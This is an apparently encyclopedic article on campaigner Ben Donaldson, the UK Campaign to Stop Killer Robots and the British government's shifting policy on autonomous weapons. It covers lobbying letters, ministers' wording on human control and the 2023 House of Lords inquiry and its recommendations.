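# Ben Donaldson, Stop Killer Robots UK and the British government's policy on autonomous weapons

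## Who is Ben Donaldson, and how did the British coalition lobby?

Ben Donaldson is a British campaigner on United Nations reform and arms control. From 2016 until the second half of 2023 he was Head of Campaigns at the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), a charity that has promoted the UN in Britain since 1945. UNA-UK belongs to the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots ("the UK campaign"), a coalition of charities, academics and technology workers who want the government to back a treaty on autonomous weapons. Donaldson signed several of the coalition's letters to ministers and co-wrote a UNA-UK briefing on autonomous weapons. Others coordinated the coalition, and sympathetic MPs and peers pressed its case in Parliament.

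### Autonomous weapons and the law

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The campaign calls these weapons "killer robots", and diplomats often call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. An armed drone whose pilot chooses each target from a ground station does not meet the definition, even if a computer does most of the flying. The Israeli Harop comes much closer to meeting it. *Killer robots*, the UNA-UK briefing (Donaldson, Carver and Allde, 2018), quoted the manufacturer's description of the Harop as a missile that "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets".

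The UK campaign wants a treaty or protocol that legally binds the states that join it. According to UNA-UK, the treaty would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target human beings, and would regulate the rest. The coalition's standard of meaningful human control requires people to understand a weapon's effects, and limit its targets, area and time of use, well enough to be responsible for each use of force. A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles could meet this standard if the crew restricted where, when and at what it fired. The treaty would ban a drone that hunted people by their body heat, however accurate it was.

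Non-governmental organisations founded the global Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2013 to seek a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and UNA-UK was a member from the start. Donaldson and his co-authors were still asking for such a ban in 2018. UNA-UK's *Campaign to stop killer robots* includes both the older call for a ban, with a moratorium by each state, and the newer aim of a treaty. The global campaign now also wants a treaty that both prohibits and regulates. Stop Killer Robots (2025) said at the UN in October 2025 that it had over 270 member organisations in more than 70 countries.

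Any such treaty would add to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, and it forbids attacks in which the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Donaldson and colleagues argued that both duties call for judgement. Fighters often have to judge from behaviour whether a combatant has surrendered, or whether someone out of uniform is fighting. Weighing likely civilian deaths against a military gain is a moral as well as an operational decision. They feared that the technology for killing would mature before any technology for deciding whether to kill. They also feared that after an unlawful attack the commander, the programmer and the supplier of the data could each blame the others, leaving nobody accountable.

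Their conclusion went further than this argument. They wrote that it was unclear how far a machine could make such judgements, yet they based the case for a ban partly on the weapons' "apparent inability" to comply with the law. Their stronger point was a precedent, the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which states agreed before anyone had fully developed the technology. Donaldson and his co-authors conceded that earlier bans had not ended the use of the weapons concerned, but said that stigma and the fear of an international response had sharply reduced it.

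The blinding-laser protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework in Geneva that came into force in 1983. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, first informally and then, from November 2017, in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which can draft possible rules. The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. At the GGE's August 2018 meeting, most states wanted to start negotiating new law, but a handful with advanced armed forces refused, and the group could recommend only that the CCW keep exploring its options. The UN General Assembly in New York has its own disarmament committee, the First Committee, which decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution. These resolutions are not binding in themselves, but they can open the way to treaty talks.

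### Donaldson's career and views

UNA-UK's *New World* (2016), the charity's magazine, listed Donaldson as Communications and Campaigns Manager at the start of that year. By the third issue, UNA-UK (2016) listed him as Head of Campaigns. Much of his work concerned how the UN Secretary-General is chosen. According to Just Security's *Ben Donaldson*, a contributor's profile, he helped found the 1 for 7 Billion campaign (now 1 for 8 Billion) in 2014, though UNA-UK dates the campaign to 2013. The campaign opposed the private bargaining among the Security Council's five permanent members that had decided earlier selections. In 2016 the candidates' names were public, and each candidate wrote a vision statement and faced a hearing in the General Assembly. Donaldson described the campaign's part in this to the civil society alliance CIVICUS, in CIVICUS's *United Nations*, and partly credited sympathetic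 states and the president of the Assembly.

He also sat on the board of Control Arms, a coalition that works to make the Arms Trade Treaty effective, and on the council of Rethinking Security, a British network of organisations and academics. According to Rethinking Security's *Ben Donaldson*, he gathered the views of UNA-UK's supporters for government reviews of security policy in 2015 and 2021.

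The second of these, the Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy, promised heavy spending on military AI. *Open Society, Closed Conversations* (Donaldson and Reeve, 2021), which Donaldson wrote with Richard Reeve, used published methodologies and freedom of information requests to compare the government's consultation of outsiders with earlier reviews. They found that public outreach had drawn less than a quarter as many contributions as in 2015. Officials had approached at least 50 per cent more outside experts than before but, in Donaldson and Reeve's view, had favoured like-minded institutions and left out humanitarian and peacebuilding charities and organisations based in the Global South. Ministers had also taken large decisions outside the review, including abolishing the Department for International Development.

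Donaldson and Reeve concluded that the government had consulted in bad faith. The fall in contributions shows that the consultation was thin, but haste could also explain that. The decisions taken elsewhere are better evidence of bad faith. Donaldson and Reeve also had a stake, since they published the paper through two organisations that wanted a larger say. Donaldson made much the same complaint about the UN. He told CIVICUS that states dominated it and kept civil society out of its decision-making structures, and he wanted the Secretary-General to appoint a senior official for civil society.

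Nobody seems to have announced when he left UNA-UK, but other records place his departure between July and November 2023. UNA-UK still called him Head of Campaigns on 14 June 2023, when it published a report of his on UN appointments. UNA-UK's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) mentions that its Head of Campaigns, whom it does not name, left during the year that began on 1 July 2023. On 30 November 2023 Rethinking Security published an article on British nuclear tests in Kiribati by "Ben Donaldson of Spoiler Alert". He has since worked as a consultant to non-governmental organisations, advising some of them on arms control and disarmament according to Devex's *Ben Donaldson*. He has also co-edited Blue Smoke, a newsletter on senior UN appointments that grew out of a working group UNA-UK helped to form in 2022.

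### The coalition and its staff

Donaldson's documented part in the UK campaign is mainly signing letters. He was one of seven people who signed Coyle's letter of June 2020 to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, and one of eleven named signatories of Folly's letter of November 2020, which student representatives of Amnesty International also signed. The third letter, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021), went to Wallace on 3 December 2021 with five signatures on behalf of the steering committee, including Donaldson's. Each person signed for an organisation, so the signatures show that UNA-UK supported the letters and that Donaldson represented it on the steering committee. They don't show who drafted the letters.

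The other four signatories in 2021 came from Amnesty International UK, Article 36, Drone Wars and the UK section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The same five organisations made up the committee in September 2020, when the coalition sent its views to the Integrated Review. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the 2020 Integrated Review* (2020) warned that individual members might not endorse every point. The wider coalition included the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Campaign Against Arms Trade, Saferworld and Scientists for Global Responsibility, which all signed the letter of November 2020.

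Maiara Folly signed that letter as coordinator. Five months earlier, Verity Coyle had been the coalition's contact, without a stated title, and by 2022 she was speaking for Amnesty. Taniel Yusef of WILPF held a separate post as coordinator for technology developers. Andrew Bailey became coordinator in April 2024, after Donaldson had left.

The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2024) advertised Bailey's post as a part-time consultancy paying £16,800 for at least 48 days' work during 2024, or at most £350 a day. The coordinator would convene the monthly meetings, recruit new member organisations, lobby the political parties, run the social media accounts and report to funders. The coalition expected roughly two days' work a week, at which rate 48 days would last less than six months. UNA-UK would hire the coordinator with money from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, and the fee equalled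 about 2 per cent of UNA-UK's spending in the year to June 2024. Member organisations also paid their own staff to work on the campaign, so the fee understates the coalition's resources, but it had only one general coordinator, who worked part-time.

### Lobbying in Parliament

With so few staff, the UK campaign depended on MPs and peers to put its case to ministers. Some MPs had already raised the subject. Hansard (2013), the official record of debates, shows that the Labour MP Nia Griffith raised "lethal autonomous robotics" in the Commons in June 2013. In December 2020, Alyn Smith of the Scottish National Party called in the Commons for Britain to support a ban. In the summer of 2021, the coalition set up and ran an informal cross-party group for sympathetic MPs and peers.

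UNA-UK's *Parliamentary champions for action on autonomous weapons* names ten members who agreed to be listed. They included Smith; Lord Browne, a former Labour Defence Secretary; Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired a Lords committee on AI; and the Bishop of Oxford. Only one of the ten, Baroness Hodgson, belonged to the governing Conservative Party. Members received commentary on the international talks, briefings on British policy and invitations to events. They did not have to commit to a treaty or any other policy, which made the group easier to join but means the list does not show how many of them supported the coalition's demands.

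In its April 2021 briefing, *The Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons*, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked whether Britain's planned and future weapons might be able to target and kill people autonomously. Members of the group then raised similar questions in Parliament. On 1 November 2021 Lord Clement-Jones asked an oral question in the Lords and spoke in favour of a legally binding instrument, and UNA-UK published an analysis of the minister's replies the same day.

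On 23 November, peers debated an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill by Lord Browne, which would have required the government to review what AI in weapons meant for British forces and what Britain was doing towards international regulation. According to *UK Stop Killer Robots*, UNA-UK's late-2022 round-up of the parliamentary work, speakers used the coalition's analysis to rebut the government's newly reworded position. Lord Browne withdrew the amendment. Peers often table amendments to make a minister respond, and this minister promised to engage with parliamentarians and civil society on the issue.

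On 31 January 2022, Jonathan Edwards, an independent MP, raised autonomous weapons with the Foreign Secretary, Liz Truss, during a Commons statement on sanctions against Russia. Hansard's *Russia* (2022) records that he quoted President Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, then asked why the government seemed reluctant to support binding rules on these weapons. UNA-UK calls this the first time a Secretary of State had to respond to an oral question on autonomous weapons in the Commons. Edwards was not on the group's published list, and he may have acted without prompting from the coalition.

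Written questions allowed more precision. After the Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy in June 2022, some of the group's members met the minister and his officials. In August and September, peers followed up with nine written questions on matters the meeting had left open, at least eight of them from Lord Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Oxford. The UK campaign then sent the group an analysis of each answer, pointing out gaps and suggesting further questions. The campaign advised members to ask specific policy questions, such as whether the government would accept weapons that identify people by biometric data, because open-ended requests for more detail drew general replies.

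The coalition faced a less friendly audience on 7 September 2022, at a hearing of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal body of MPs and peers. The group took evidence from six witnesses, with Lord Clement-Jones as co-chair. APPG AI's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022) lists Yusef for the UK campaign, Coyle for Amnesty, the Bishop of Oxford, two researchers, and Daniel Clarke of the defence company Rebellion Defence. Coyle called for a treaty, while Clarke argued that precision weapons had made war safer for civilians. UNA-UK's round-up names every witness except Clarke.

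The all-party group recommended an internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons and British leadership on standards, but not a treaty. It added that responsibly developed systems could give Britain an advantage over its rivals. The group had earlier polled its own community on whether British forces should make full use of autonomous weapons, and the answers split almost evenly across the four options.

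On 18 October the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent supporter of regulation, lectured to members of the Lords. The Lord Speaker hosted the event and Lord Clement-Jones chaired it. By then UNA-UK had counted over 20 parliamentary questions, 10 oral interventions and three events in about two years. This is the campaign's own count of its activity. The questions include the nine from that summer, and a few peers account for a large share of the other items. The coalition continued this approach under its next coordinator, and in February 2025 the MP Melanie Ward chaired a parliamentary roundtable at which experts discussed the case for a treaty.

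The most ambitious request of 2022 was for a special one-year inquiry by a Lords select committee, which could call ministers and publish findings that the government had to answer. Peers approved a committee on AI in weapon systems for 2023. UNA-UK's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2023) lists the committee's creation among the successes of the charity's work on autonomous weapons but does not explain how the Lords chose the subject.

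## Why does the British government oppose a treaty, and how did the campaign answer?

By the time peers approved that committee, campaigners and ministers had been arguing about a treaty for almost ten years. Ministers opposed one throughout, but they changed how they described the weapons Britain would not build.

### The government's legal case

The government argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It made this case most fully in its 2024 submission, *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, where it argued that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to every weapon whatever its technology, so autonomy creates "no gap in the application of IHL". According to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister in the Lords, said in January 2022 that using any weapon that does not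 distinguish between combatants and civilians would be unlawful, whether or not it has autonomous functions. On this reasoning, banning a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is redundant because using it is already illegal, and banning one that can comply is harmful because it takes away a lawful weapon.

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from this provision. Goldie explained in a written answer of 20 September 2022 on Parallel Parliament that serving military lawyers carry out the reviews in Britain and that their findings inform the instructions for each weapon.

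The government does not publish these reviews. In a debate on 23 November 2021, Lord Browne accepted that they took place but asked why Parliament, which approves the money for the weapons, could not see them (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces Bill Debate*, 2021). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the lawyers apply general rules to a weapon that picks its own targets, or whether other countries' lawyers would reach the same conclusions.

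The government says nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States answer for the unlawful acts of their forces, and trained operators and commanders answer for how they use a weapon. This settles who ought to be responsible, which was one of Donaldson's worries in 2018, but it is less clear whether a court could convict a commander who relied in good faith on a tested system that then attacked the wrong people. The ministry itself listed a possible "responsibility gap" among the challenges of military AI in its June 2022 policy.

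The government also expects autonomy to protect civilians, because better and faster analysis could help commanders follow IHL. It wants every country likely to build autonomous weapons to take part in negotiating any new rules, so it calls the CCW's consensus rule "crucial". A treaty that the main military powers did not join would restrain Britain but not them.

UNA-UK had answered that argument in early 2021 by citing the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. States negotiated both outside the CCW, and Britain at first objected to doing so but later joined both treaties. The precedent only partly helps the campaign, because the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, which is the outcome the government warns about.

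The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also disagrees with the government. Its view carries particular weight because the Geneva Conventions give it a formal role in the law of war. When a peer asked about the ICRC's call for a binding instrument in January 2022, Goldie replied that IHL was already a robust framework, according to Parallel Parliament. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, was still calling for a binding instrument in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

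### The letters

In April 2015 Donaldson was the contact for a letter from the heads of five organisations to the Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond. Article 36's *UK should be at the forefront of international discussions* (2015) reproduces the letter. The signatories wanted Britain to support the principle of "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to combine its scattered statements into one national policy.

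Donaldson signed a letter dated 9 April 2018 to Boris Johnson, then Foreign Secretary (Article 36, 2018). Only three of the twelve signatures came from campaigning organisations, and most of the others came from businesses, including an AI company and a robot maker. The signatories asked the government to "articulate its commitment to meaningful human control over weapon systems" at that week's GGE meeting, and hoped it would then lead the way towards an international obligation. They argued that once a society lets algorithms choose targets for weapons, it is hard to see what it could refuse to let algorithms do. They added that the commitment they wanted "will not limit innovation in AI".

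The Foreign Office replied in May. It repeated that people must oversee weapons but said that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient, according to UNA-UK's *UK must adopt cooperative approach to stop development of killer robots*. That October the government said it opposed any ban "that would prejudice legitimate technological advances", according to Amnesty International UK.

The coalition put more searching questions to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, in a letter of 20 November 2020. British experts had written in a paper for the GGE that automating parts of targeting could bring "humanitarian benefits". Donaldson and his co-signatories asked what these were and what "examples or experiences" supported the claim. As Article 36's *Letter to the UK government* shows, they also worried that the government's idea of human control relied too heavily on research and development.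 They wanted controls, when a weapon is used, on where and for how long it operates and what it may attack. Lastly, they asked whether policy had changed, given that General Sir Nick Carter, the head of the armed forces, had told Sky News that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots.

The Ministry of Defence (2021) replied on 4 January 2021, through an arms control unit it shared with the Foreign Office. Officials wrote that there had been "no change in UK policy" and that no British weapon would be able to attack without human control. Their only comment on the humanitarian benefits was that technology supporting compliance with international humanitarian law could better protect people who are not fighting. They therefore argued that a treaty that "hampers the legitimate development and use of such technologies" would be counterproductive.

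Officials had addressed the question about Carter but not the one about evidence. Their objection also applied only to a treaty that hampers legitimate technology, and they did not show that every treaty would. In response, UNA-UK asked the government for any research it had done on how a treaty would affect technology that protects civilians. Officials gave no case in which autonomy had spared civilians, though a more precise weapon may well do so.

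When the steering committee wrote to Wallace again on 3 December 2021, it could point to 69 states that wanted a treaty. Donaldson and the four other signatories asked for one that "prohibits the development of weapons systems capable of targeting humans autonomously" and secures meaningful human control over all other weapons. They argued on moral grounds that machines should not reduce people to objects to detect and kill, and on legal grounds that nobody could ensure such weapons would distinguish civilians from combatants. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also wanted a guarantee that the products of publicly funded university research would never be used in a lethal autonomous weapon. The signatories asked Wallace "to clarify whether a human will always be in the loop" when British forces decide to use lethal force.

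### How the wording changed

They asked because ministers had begun to describe British policy differently. The old wording was that Britain had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and "no intention of developing them". It was not meant to be binding even in its earliest version, in June 2013, when the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told MPs that Britain had "no plans at present" to develop such weapons but would not make this a formal moratorium, as Article 36 noted.

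The promise also depended on what "fully autonomous" meant. The Ministry of Defence's definition, restated in 2017, required a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent". In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the 2023 Lords inquiry, the academic Christian Enemark took this to cover only weapons controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI. On that reading, Britain could have kept its promise while building a drone that found and killed people by itself. In April 2018, a Lords committee on AI called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of other governments. Two months later, the ministry said it had no plans to change it.

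On 1 November 2021 several peers pressed Goldie to promise that a person would take part in every decision to kill. She twice replied that British forces "do not use systems that employ lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement" (Parallel Parliament, 2021). UNA-UK objected in *Government refuses to rule out development of lethal autonomous weapons* that ministers might decide some contexts required no human involvement. It also found the new wording less reassuring than the old.

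The objection was sound, but it overrated the old formula. Donaldson and his co-authors had complained in 2018 that the definition behind that formula gave "the green light" to a highly controversial degree of autonomy. Goldie's words fell further short of the January 2021 letter, in which officials had promised that no British weapon would be capable of attacking without human control. Goldie described only what the armed forces were using at the time.

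The government soon returned to its old wording. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament, probably from January 2022, it called its position "clear and unchanged" and repeated the sentence in full. It then promised meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". Ministers evidently distinguished autonomous weapons from fully autonomous ones, and were willing to deploy those that were not fully autonomous.

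In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its policy of June 2022, the Ministry of Defence called it "not acceptable" for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, and repeated that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. It no longer mentioned higher-level intent. It said that a person could be involved by supervising the weapon in real time, or by controlling it through "operational parameters" set in advance. The policy therefore permits what most people in the debate would call an autonomous weapon, one that chooses and attacks targets with nobody watching, provided that someone has set suitable limits.

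The coalition welcomed the end of the old definition but complained that context-appropriate involvement "could mean almost anything". In the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, members noted that the ministry had not mentioned limits on how long or over what area a weapon could be used, or the need to understand what would trigger an attack. Three months later Goldie said officials were still working on a "further elaboration" of the concept.

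In its 2024 submission, the government combined the two formulas. It defined fully autonomous weapons as those that work without "context appropriate human involvement" or for which no person is responsible and accountable, and said that Britain had no intention of developing them and that no other state should either. This is a better promise than the 2017 one because it could rule out a weapon that engineers can build today. But the government still judges for itself how much involvement each context requires. It wrote that the involvement must result in "meaningful human control", the campaign's phrase, and listed factors to consider, such as the threat and the surroundings, but it set no minimum.

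Labour has not changed course since it took office in July 2024. In opposition, Lord Coaker was one of the peers who pressed Goldie for an unequivocal promise of human oversight. When he was asked in October 2024, as a defence minister, whether Britain supported a treaty, he pointed to the talks in the CCW, UK Defence Journal reported. Two years later an MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. According to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran replied on 20 October 2026, listing UN discussions, work with NATO and "practical risk-reduction measures", but no treaty.

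### Definitions, research and autonomous ships

After the June 2022 policy, the Bishop of Oxford, one of the coalition's allies in Parliament, asked whether the ministry would support a treaty prohibiting the weapons it found unacceptable. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) records Goldie's answer of 5 September. She said no, partly because she considered IHL sufficient and partly because states had not agreed on definitions. A treaty "would have to ban undefined systems", she said, and could "severely impact legitimate research".

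The UK campaign replied that agreeing on definitions is the negotiators' job. The government had once wanted the GGE to do this. In November 2017 it told UNA-UK and Article 36 that the group should concentrate on "establishing working definitions" of autonomous weapons and of meaningful human control, according to Article 36's *UK urged to show leadership on defining global standard for control* (2017). By November 2021 Goldie was telling peers that consensus on a definition had proved impossible. Although years of failure make success doubtful, they are a weak reason to stop negotiators from trying, since Britain could refuse to sign a treaty that was too vague. The ministry had also just described a class of weapons clearly enough to reject it.

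The worry about research is more substantial, because software that helps a drone to recognise people can also have civilian uses. In reply, the campaign pointed out in UNA-UK's round-up of 2022 that the government wanted new legislation for remotely piloted and autonomous ships, to stop "regulatory hurdles becoming a blocker for the pace of innovation". This raises the question of why new law would help innovation in shipping but harm it in weapons.

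A domestic law on autonomous ships would let their makers operate them legally, while a treaty ban would prohibit certain weapons, so a government can consistently want the first and fear the second. The comparison shows that ministers have no general objection to new law on autonomous machines. It applies better to the part of the proposed treaty that would regulate weapons rather than ban them, since clear rules on permitted weapons could help companies plan. Much would depend on how the treaty was drafted. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans weapons specifically designed to blind, and armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

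### Two weapons under both standards

Suppose a warship's captain expects an attack by hypersonic missiles, which may arrive too fast for a sailor to react. She switches the ship's defences to automatic for one hour and limits them to firing at objects with the speed and path of a missile, in a sector of sky she knows to be free of airliners. The government would accept this, and gave a similar example in 2022 to show why constant supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint". The campaign probably would too, since its analysis of Goldie's answers listed missile defence among the systems that such limits can help keep under meaningful human control. Its treaty would require the captain to maintain that control, while British policy requires suitable human involvement without specifying the limits.

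Suppose an officer sends a drone over two square kilometres of countryside for half an hour, set to attack anyone whose outline matches a person carrying a rifle. Like the captain, he has limited the time, the area and the target. The treaty that the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots outlined in April 2021 would still prohibit the drone, because it would ban all systems that sense and target people.

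The case would take longer to settle under British policy. The officer has set the drone's operational parameters, which can count as context-appropriate involvement. The ministry's lawyers would have to ask whether the drone could tell a soldier from a farmer with a shotgun and recognise someone trying to surrender. The published policy would not forbid a drone that could do both. Otherwise, the lawyers should reject it or confine it to places where the problem would not arise.

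The two sides therefore differ most over whether people are a special kind of target. International humanitarian law (IHL) has no specific rule against letting a machine select an enemy fighter. The campaign accepts this but says the law should change. The government can be right that IHL applies to every weapon even if, as the campaign argues, IHL does not settle whether machines should select people as targets.

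The campaign's legal argument is weaker than its moral one. If weapons that target people could never reliably distinguish civilians from combatants, existing law would already forbid their use, as the government says. A specific ban would still be clearer than dozens of national reviews, many of them secret. The moral argument does not depend on accuracy, since even a drone that never made a mistake would treat people as objects to detect and kill. Someone who cares mainly about the number of civilian deaths might still prefer that drone to an artillery barrage.

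In the summer of 2022, the Bishop of Oxford asked ministers whether a person would supervise every decision to take a human life, and what the government made of the ethical problems that the ICRC had raised about weapons that target people. Goldie did not promise such supervision, saying that human control did not always require supervision in real time. She said the government was "very aware" of the concerns, but she did not say what it made of them.

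## What did the House of Lords inquiry conclude, and what did the government accept?

Ministers can leave out the difficult part when they answer a written question, as Goldie had done with the Bishop of Oxford, but a select committee can question them in person and compare their answers with other evidence. The coalition had wanted such an inquiry, and Lord Clement-Jones proposed one on AI in weapon systems. In December 2022 the Lords Liaison Committee, which considers subjects for special inquiries, recommended it from twenty proposals, according to UNA-UK. The Lords set up the select committee on 31 January 2023, and it reported on 1 December.

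### Members and witnesses

Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons who sits with no party, chaired the committee. At least three of its thirteen members were on the coalition's published list of parliamentary allies: Lord Clement-Jones, Lord Browne and Baroness Hodgson. Others had defence backgrounds, including Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, and Lord Hamilton, a former Conservative defence minister. Drone Wars UK complained that the members all belonged to Britain's political and military establishment, though some were also allies of the campaign that Drone Wars UK belongs to.

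The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK. At least five of the witnesses belonged to Stop Killer Robots or worked with it: Verity Coyle, Richard Moyes, Noel Sharkey, Laura Nolan and Taniel Yusef. Lord Hamilton later told the Lords that he did not understand why the committee had seen so many of them (Hansard, 2024).

UNA-UK had said it looked forward to contributing to the inquiry, but there is no sign that Donaldson gave evidence, or that UNA-UK or the UK campaign made a submission in its own name. Member organisations and individual supporters argued the coalition's case.

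### What the coalition's members told the committee

Article 36 and Drone Wars UK sent written evidence in April 2023. Writing for Article 36, Minor argued in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)* that existing law gives no guidance on how long a single attack may last or how large an area it may cover. An autonomous weapon can extend both, so the commander who launches it has to judge the risk to civilians with only a vague idea of what it will strike, where and when. Minor wanted a treaty to provide this guidance.

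She also gave the committee a list of questions for the government. She asked whether it would accept a weapon whose target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack, could change after someone had switched the weapon on, or one whose users did not know what else might trigger it.

Burt's *Written Evidence (AIW0008)* for Drone Wars UK cited the record of highly automated air defences, including the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two attacks by Patriot missile batteries on friendly aircraft in 2003. He argued that operators had gone from active controllers to passive supervisors of systems too fast and complex for them to check. This argument counts against any policy that relies on a person at the console. It is also awkward for the campaign, which usually cites missile defence as a form of autonomy that people can control.

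Peers repeatedly asked the campaigners for a real example of a killer robot. Coyle, of Amnesty International, offered the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone with autonomous functions that its users can turn on and off. Moyes, who ran Article 36 and coordinated the global campaign, could not name a weapon in use that was plainly beyond human control. The AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) from 8 June records that he placed the Harop on the boundary of what was acceptable. He said sentry guns on the Korean border could already target people by themselves, although nobody used them in that mode. He thought it would be easier to ban such weapons before armies came to rely on them. Moyes told Lord Hamilton that he would still ban the guns if North Korea had identical ones.

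On 27 April, Hamilton asked Coyle whether she would scrap Phalanx, a gun on Royal Navy ships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles and aircraft. According to the AI in Weapon Systems Committee's transcript, she replied that a treaty should ban autonomous weapons that target people. Hamilton pointed out that an attacking aircraft would have a person in it. Lord Lisvane concluded that she would ban Phalanx, and she answered, "If it is targeting humans, yes." Later in the session she said she had misspoken, and that the treaty should regulate Phalanx rather than ban it because it worked within a defined time and space and did not learn.

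The exchange exposed an ambiguity in the campaign's demand. Minor's proposal, in her evidence, to ban weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" could resolve it. The ban would not cover a gun that reacts to an aircraft's radar signature, even if the gun killed the pilot. Negotiators could write that rule into a treaty, but it would protect soldiers on foot from autonomous attack without protecting pilots.

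Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics, told the AI in Weapon Systems Committee that nobody could guarantee that autonomous weapons would comply with IHL. He described US marines in Afghanistan who had cornered a group of insurgents, saw that they were carrying a coffin, and let them pass. He said an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them all, and that if engineers programmed it to spare people with coffins, every insurgent would carry one. On 29 June, Nolan, a software engineer who became interested in the subject after Google asked her to work on a military AI project, gave a more general reason. She said that judging whether civilian harm is excessive requires knowing the military value of the attack. The committee recorded her argument that this value depends on the wider strategy, which only a commander can know.

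These are good arguments against leaving legal judgements to software. But the government held that people make those judgements when they plan an attack and set the weapon's limits. Nolan replied that commanders cannot reliably predict the harm from an attack whose exact time, place and target they have not chosen. The strength of that reply depends on how tight the limits are. Moyes said he did not feel "a million miles away from UK officials" on the need for human control, and he sat on the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel. He differed from officials mainly in wanting international rules.

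### The case for military AI

According to Drone Wars UK's *The arms race towards autonomous weapons*, the committee had heard on 20 April from the software company Palantir, the technology company Fujitsu, the research institute RAND Europe and King's College London. Palantir, which sells software for military AI, also urged peers in its written *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) to consider AI and autonomy in their wider operational setting. Supporters of the technology told the inquiry that autonomous weapons could be faster and more accurate than existing ones, reduce casualties and take over dangerous work. The committee judged the net effect "difficult" to determine and reported that the ministry acknowledged this.

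On 29 June Lord Houghton complained that the committee wanted to make progress while "the witnesses want to add complexity". He asked Nolan, Yusef and Christian Enemark to accept "proceed with caution" as a policy, provided that the armed forces never adopted a weapon whose behaviour nobody could understand or forecast, and that every weapon remained under meaningful human control. He suggested that machines might then take on more of the legal judgements as the technology improved. Enemark objected that only a human being could weigh proportionality. Yusef agreed with proceeding cautiously but said that caution called for a legally binding instrument. The committee used Houghton's phrase as the title of its report.

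Ministry witnesses had told the inquiry that legal reviews of new weapons would keep them within the law, and that a "conscious, accountable human actor" was still necessary. On 7 September the committee questioned James Cartlidge, the Minister for Defence Procurement, along with a general and a senior official, about the procurement, use and regulation of autonomous weapons. In Forces News' *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems*, Cartlidge took the familiar position that there should be context-appropriate human involvement.

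### What the committee recommended

*Proceed with Caution* contained 36 conclusions and recommendations, which the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) reproduces in full. Peers accepted that AI could bring important military benefits and did not suggest giving it up. They wanted the government to put its slogan of "ambitious, safe, responsible" into practice.

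The committee first asked for definitions. It defined a fully autonomous weapon much as the campaign defines an autonomous weapon, except that the weapon had to use lethal force. A partially autonomous weapon would have some autonomy in functions such as identifying or engaging targets. The first definition was hardly radical, since it used the same words as draft articles that Britain, the United States and four other countries had put forward in Geneva in March 2023. Minor had quoted those words to the committee.

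The committee came close to the campaign's position on human control. It wanted the government to build "meaningful human control" into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deployed, and to ensure control at each stage from design to use. Peers recognised that when, where and for how long a weapon operates affect whether control is sufficient. But they did not propose a minimum level of control, and none of the 36 points would ban a weapon because it targets people.

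The committee then called for "a swift agreement of an effective international instrument on lethal AWS". It added that Britain should lead the effort and that "non-compliant systems should be prohibited", meaning those that fail to meet agreed criteria for compliance with IHL. Drone Wars UK overstated this as "unequivocal" support for a treaty. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the official summary, explains that the outcome could be a legally binding treaty or non-binding measures clarifying existing law, and that "each approach has its advocates". The committee left the legal form open, so a treaty would satisfy its recommendation, but a strong political declaration might too.

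The committee went further on nuclear weapons and wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It warned that hackers might break into an AI system used in nuclear command, that officers might mistake the system's statistical guesses for facts, and that its speed would leave leaders less time to think.

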